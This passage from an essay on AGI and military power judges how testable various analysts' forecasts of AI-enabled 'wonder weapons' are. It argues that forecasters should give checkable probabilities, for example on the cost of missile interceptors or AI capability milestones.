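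Aschenbrenner forecast that AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, so readers will soon be able to judge whether he was right. Even if he was, that would not support his claim about nuclear weapons, though some readers may think it does. AI could automate research by then without finding a way to track submarines.

Mitre's claim has the opposite fault, because it is hard to find evidence against a weapon nobody can describe. If AGI arrived and no wonder weapon appeared for ten years, he could still say that one might have appeared, or might appear later. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly leave room for "unknown unknowns".

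Skeptics can also hedge their claims so much that they are hard to disprove. Stokes's claim about dominance would be consistent with almost any outcome, including one in which the leading state dominated its rivals after a year of hard work. The claim would be more informative if he estimated how long it might take to turn a lead in AGI into dominance, or named an achievement that would change his mind.

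Pimpale hedges his forecast with "might," but it can still be proved wrong. It requires military hardware to become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and it requires satellites to find submarines. The prices of commercial rocket launches and star trackers will be fairly easy to check. He expects the United States to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, but the public may never learn what it can detect underwater. If hardware prices have barely moved by 2035, his forecast will be in serious trouble, while Mitre's will be unaffected.

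Vague hedging does little harm when it is used to justify modest precautions, such as better security at AI laboratories. It is much more dangerous when it is used to justify an all-out race or a preventive attack, because opponents of the attack could not show that the feared weapon was impossible. Unsupported confidence is more dangerous than vague hedging from the start, because a rival may believe a confident claim even if the leading state's own experts don't.

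RAND has pointed out that nobody can know for certain how AI will develop, but forecasters can still give odds. An analyst who can't put a useful probability on a wonder weapon could estimate the chance that a missile interceptor will cost a tenth of today's price by 2035, or that an AI agent will get into a well-defended test network within two years. If several analysts did this, readers could see who had been right before any government had to rely on claims about wonder weapons.
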